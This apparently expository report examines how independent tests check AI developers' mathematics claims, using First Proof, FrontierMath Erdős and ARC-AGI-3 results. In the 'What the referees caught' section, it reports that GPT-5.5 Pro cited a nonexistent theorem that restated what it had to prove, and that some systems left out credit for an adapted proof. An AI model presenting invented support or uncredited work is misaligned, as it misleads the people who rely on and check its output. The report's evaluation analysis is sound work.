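| Source of bias | Same prompt and task | Same system, new tasks | Outsiders' own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky attempt | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A prompt fitted to one task | Remains | Removed | Removed |
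| A favourable type of task | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| The developer's generous grading | Remains if outsiders reuse her grader | Remains if outsiders reuse her grader | Removed |
| The outsiders' own choices | Little influence | Some influence | Most influence |

None of these reruns can refute a claim that a system succeeded at least once. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is an 82% chance that all twenty of an outsider's reruns will fail. Outsiders who doubt that the success was real should check the original output and the record of how the developer got it.

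### Outside scores that differ from the developer's

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 four months later, it scored about 10%. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released o3 was also not the version OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores could therefore be accurate, though only the lower one described the model that people could buy. The gap between them doesn't measure how selective OpenAI had been.

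A harness can change a score just as much when an outsider does all the testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

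The two headline scores also came from different settings for how long the model reasons. With both harnesses on the "high" setting, the gap was wider (54.8% against 99.9%), and the better result cost less than half as much. OpenAI's preferred figure is fair for customers whose software preserves the model's reasoning in the same way. Other customers may do much worse, and they can see this only because ARC Prize published both scores.

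### First Proof's second batch

First Proof's organisers let companies run their own models on the first batch of problems, as OpenAI did in February 2026. For the second batch, the organisers did all the testing themselves. Nature called this second round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the models' training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected problems between March and May that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors filed statements in advance about how novel and difficult their problems were, and agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. An expert checked each human proof, and the organisers chose ten problems from different fields.

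The four systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem, and three harnesses that university teams had built around publicly available models. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. The organisers ran the systems on their own cloud account and published the code, logs and costs.

Thirty experts then graded the answers, with two or three referees for each. A random animal name hid which system had written each answer. The referees could rate an answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. When a referee was unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked whether a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

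There were 39 answers instead of 40, because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil, one of the university harnesses, with nothing to submit for problem 6. The pass totals in this table were tallied from the published verdicts.

| System | Main base model | Passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
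| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that no single system scored 70%, because this count combines the successes of all four. The best system passed on 60% of the problems, and 17 of the 39 answers (44%) passed. Someone who wanted all seven proofs would have had to pay for several systems and then work out which answers were right, and the organisers needed a room full of experts to do that.

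The combined figure is like pass@4 with a different system for each attempt. If the systems had succeeded independently at their observed rates, together they would have solved about nine problems in ten (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.91). They solved only seven because they tended to succeed on the same problems, which may be partly because three of them used the same model.

Even with published verdicts, people can report the comparison in different ways. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by that harness's developers, leaves out problem 6, where the harness had a technical failure, and reports six solutions to GPT-5.5 Pro's four on the other nine problems. GPT-5.5 Pro solved problem 6, so the lead across all ten is six to five. Excluding a technical failure is defensible, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem, but a buyer also needs to know that the system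 sometimes returns nothing. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the best result at "six or seven".

### What the referees caught

Expert graders caught errors that a hopeful developer could easily miss. On problem 4, in geometry, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced its answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented statement was essentially what the model had been asked to prove. On problem 5, the model applied a published result beyond the cases it covers, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find.

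The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, may have made such answers more likely because it told the model to keep working until it had a complete proof. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 also failed, but it stated clearly that the proof was incomplete.

The referees also found successes that the problems' authors had not anticipated. ProofCouncil solved problem 5, about a randomly driven equation, with a new argument that proved a slightly stronger result than the human proof. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

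Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who also contributed the problem. Two of them didn't cite Schwartz's paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the argument. The proofs were correct, so they passed. A company that announced one as original mathematics would have misled people about where the main idea came from, and a proof checker such as Lean would not have caught the missing credit.

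Running each problem once rules out retries but leaves the pass rates uncertain. If the ten problems are a random sample of similar ones, six passes give a 95% interval of 31% to 83% for the pass rate, so the ranking of the top three systems is very uncertain. Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own each passed five problems, although Moonshot cost about 41 times as much, so these results don't show whether the extra computing power helped.

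### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems from October 2 to 5, 2026. Known proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to Jiang and colleagues, a wrong proof could earn a negative score, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result earned zero for correctness. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, a system should submit a proof only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

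An answer passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, a threshold that allowed small, easily repaired errors. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists who built each system and which models it used.

| System | Base models | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
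| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the combined score was 100%, although no single system solved all ten. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, one more than the published verdicts gave it. First Proof may also have credited it with problem 6.

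The models probably did improve between June and October, but two sets of ten problems are too small to show by how much. A system that solved 60% of such problems would score exactly five about one time in five, and exactly seven about as often. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Pooling would give ProofCouncil 15 passes out of 20, which wouldn't describe either the June version or the October version.

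### A test on 68 open problems

First Proof's problems all have known solutions, so outsiders can't use them to find out how often a model solves open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test for that in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open on Bloom's Erdős website in August 2026. These became 68 conjectures, some of which are parts or versions of the same problem.

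A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Bloom checked the formal statements that the project had translated automatically. A separate program checks that the submitted proof proves the exact statement without hidden assumptions, so nobody has to judge whether it is convincing. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two Claude models (Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. Fable 5's score of zero doesn't conflict with its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which shows only that the model can solve at least one open problem.

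Third-party reruns can also contain mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom had no published price for Astra, so their software charged it at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572. They recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because the model paced its work according to a display that overstated how much money was left. But readers can assess the problem because Adamczewski and Bloom disclosed both it and the excluded solution.

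They also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and kept these out of the benchmark score.

| Conjecture | Attempts solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten solutions to the first two conjectures cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. The score of two out of 68 therefore seems fairly stable at that budget, though a larger budget would probably raise it. Astra's lead over the other models also looks real, although it rests on only two conjectures. Astra solved them in all eight of the extra attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs.

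Selective reporting could also have made the cost look far lower. A developer who published only the cheapest solution to each conjecture could truthfully have reported solving five for a total of $1,586. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture solved. In the benchmark run alone, the intended budget was about $10,000 for each of the two conjectures solved.

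Adamczewski and Bloom also made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 other conjectures and solved none. If three attempts at a conjecture all fail, the true success rate on it could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The 3% score is also not comparable with the roughly 9.3% from OpenAI's October release, because the models differed and Bloom deliberately picked hard problems, while OpenAI used 4,000 problems it chose itself.

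### Weak elicitation and missing models

An outsider who uses a poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. In the October results for First Proof, systems built on Astra passed four, seven and nine times, so someone who had tested Astra only through MerLean would have badly underrated it. But these systems also differed in their other models and tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness code alone.

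This matters most for Humanize, the only system in the test whose model, Kimi K3, anyone can download. First Proof concluded from Humanize's score of zero that downloadable models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. Kimi K3 probably is well behind, since every answer contained major errors. But because it was tested with only one harness, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the model.

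Organisers can guard against weak elicitation by letting developers supply the prompt or harness before they see the problems. First Proof did this with OpenAI's prompt and Anthropic's Siege. The problems were new, so a developer could prepare for research mathematics in general but not for those ten questions. Publishing the logs also helps, because a developer who thinks the outsiders set the model up badly can point to the step that went wrong. The Princeton team found signs that a timing fault had corrupted at least four calls in its June run.

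A stricter test can also understate ability. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability.

Outsiders often can't test a company's best model. First Proof accepts only systems built on publicly available models, so that mathematicians learn about tools they can use. According to the Chinese-language news report *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), this rule kept Google's mathematics system Aletheia out of the second batch, and OpenAI was the only large technology company to enter. Organisers can test a public model even if its developer expects a bad score and stays away, but they can't test an internal model unless the company volunteers it.

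Adamczewski and Bloom partly avoided this problem by testing Astra before its release. Early access lets outsiders publish a score while people are still reading the company's own claims. But the company decides who gets access, and an evaluator who wants to test the next model may hesitate to publish an unfavorable result. A written agreement that the evaluator can publish any result would reduce that pressure.

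### Dropping the problems that models solve

Evaluators want hard problems, so they often try candidates on current models and discard the ones the models solve. This biases the test against those models. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 candidates and a 20% chance of solving each of 50 others, for an average of 50%. If the evaluators run it once and drop every problem it solves, about 10 of the easier problems and 40 of the harder ones will remain. The model's expected score on those is 32%.

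Before the second batch, the contributors tried their problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers discarded two candidates at this stage because published results led quickly to the answers. Discarding them probably had little effect on the scores. If ProofCouncil had been given both and solved them, it would have scored 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%). FrontierMath Erdős has a stronger filter because it includes only open problems, which excludes any that an earlier model had solved.

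Filtering is reasonable for a test meant to track progress on hard problems, but readers can mistake the result for a success rate on ordinary research. Evaluators can prevent this by reporting how many candidate problems they dropped and what the models scored on them. They can also draw problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does with conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Random sampling removes the evaluator's taste as well as the developer's, although somebody still has to decide which papers to sample from.

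### Money, expectations and blind grading

Good evaluations are expensive, and AI companies are among those most willing to pay for them. First Proof received unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tested. For the second batch, the money was spent on creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funding for the referees. None of it went to the editorial board or the directors. The organisers also raised money from foundations, and their backers for the third batch included DARPA, a US military research agency.

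These arrangements don't prove that donors have no influence, since an organisation that depends on a donor may avoid offending it even if nobody asks it to. Publishing every answer and referee report is a stronger safeguard because a critic can regrade the answers without knowing who paid. Epoch AI's early work on FrontierMath had weaker safeguards. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. A set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see would have addressed the concern about access, and earlier disclosure would have let readers judge whether the funding mattered.

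People who build or discuss a test's entrants can also have conflicts of interest. Tao, who describes First Proof as an independent assessment, was also a principal investigator on Moonshot, the UCLA harness in the second batch. All fourteen people credited with Moonshot, including Tao, co-wrote the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which disclosed the connection but put the number at nine. These ties didn't affect the grading, because the referees didn't know which answers came from UCLA.

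Blind grading protects against a referee's hopes for a particular system, but not against their feelings about AI in general, because everyone at First Proof knew that machines had written all the answers. One referee complained that an answer had failed to cite the referee's own paper, and may well have been annoyed. The answer still passed, helped by the organisers' instruction not to fail a correct proof for bad writing or citations. The published summaries of the second batch also mention no disagreement among referees about whether an answer should pass. To test for a general bias, the organisers could mix in human proofs, edited into the same style, and see whether referees treat them differently.

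Blinding matters even more in robot testing, where a person has to put the objects back before every attempt. Someone who expects one control program to fail may place a cup slightly closer to the edge of the table, or stop the arm sooner when it pauses. To compare two programs fairly, the tester can arrange the scene before software randomly chooses which program runs first. The tester then restores the scene for the other program and scores both before learning their names. Blinding does less to correct the success rates themselves, which will still be too high for both programs if the tester habitually sets up easy scenes.
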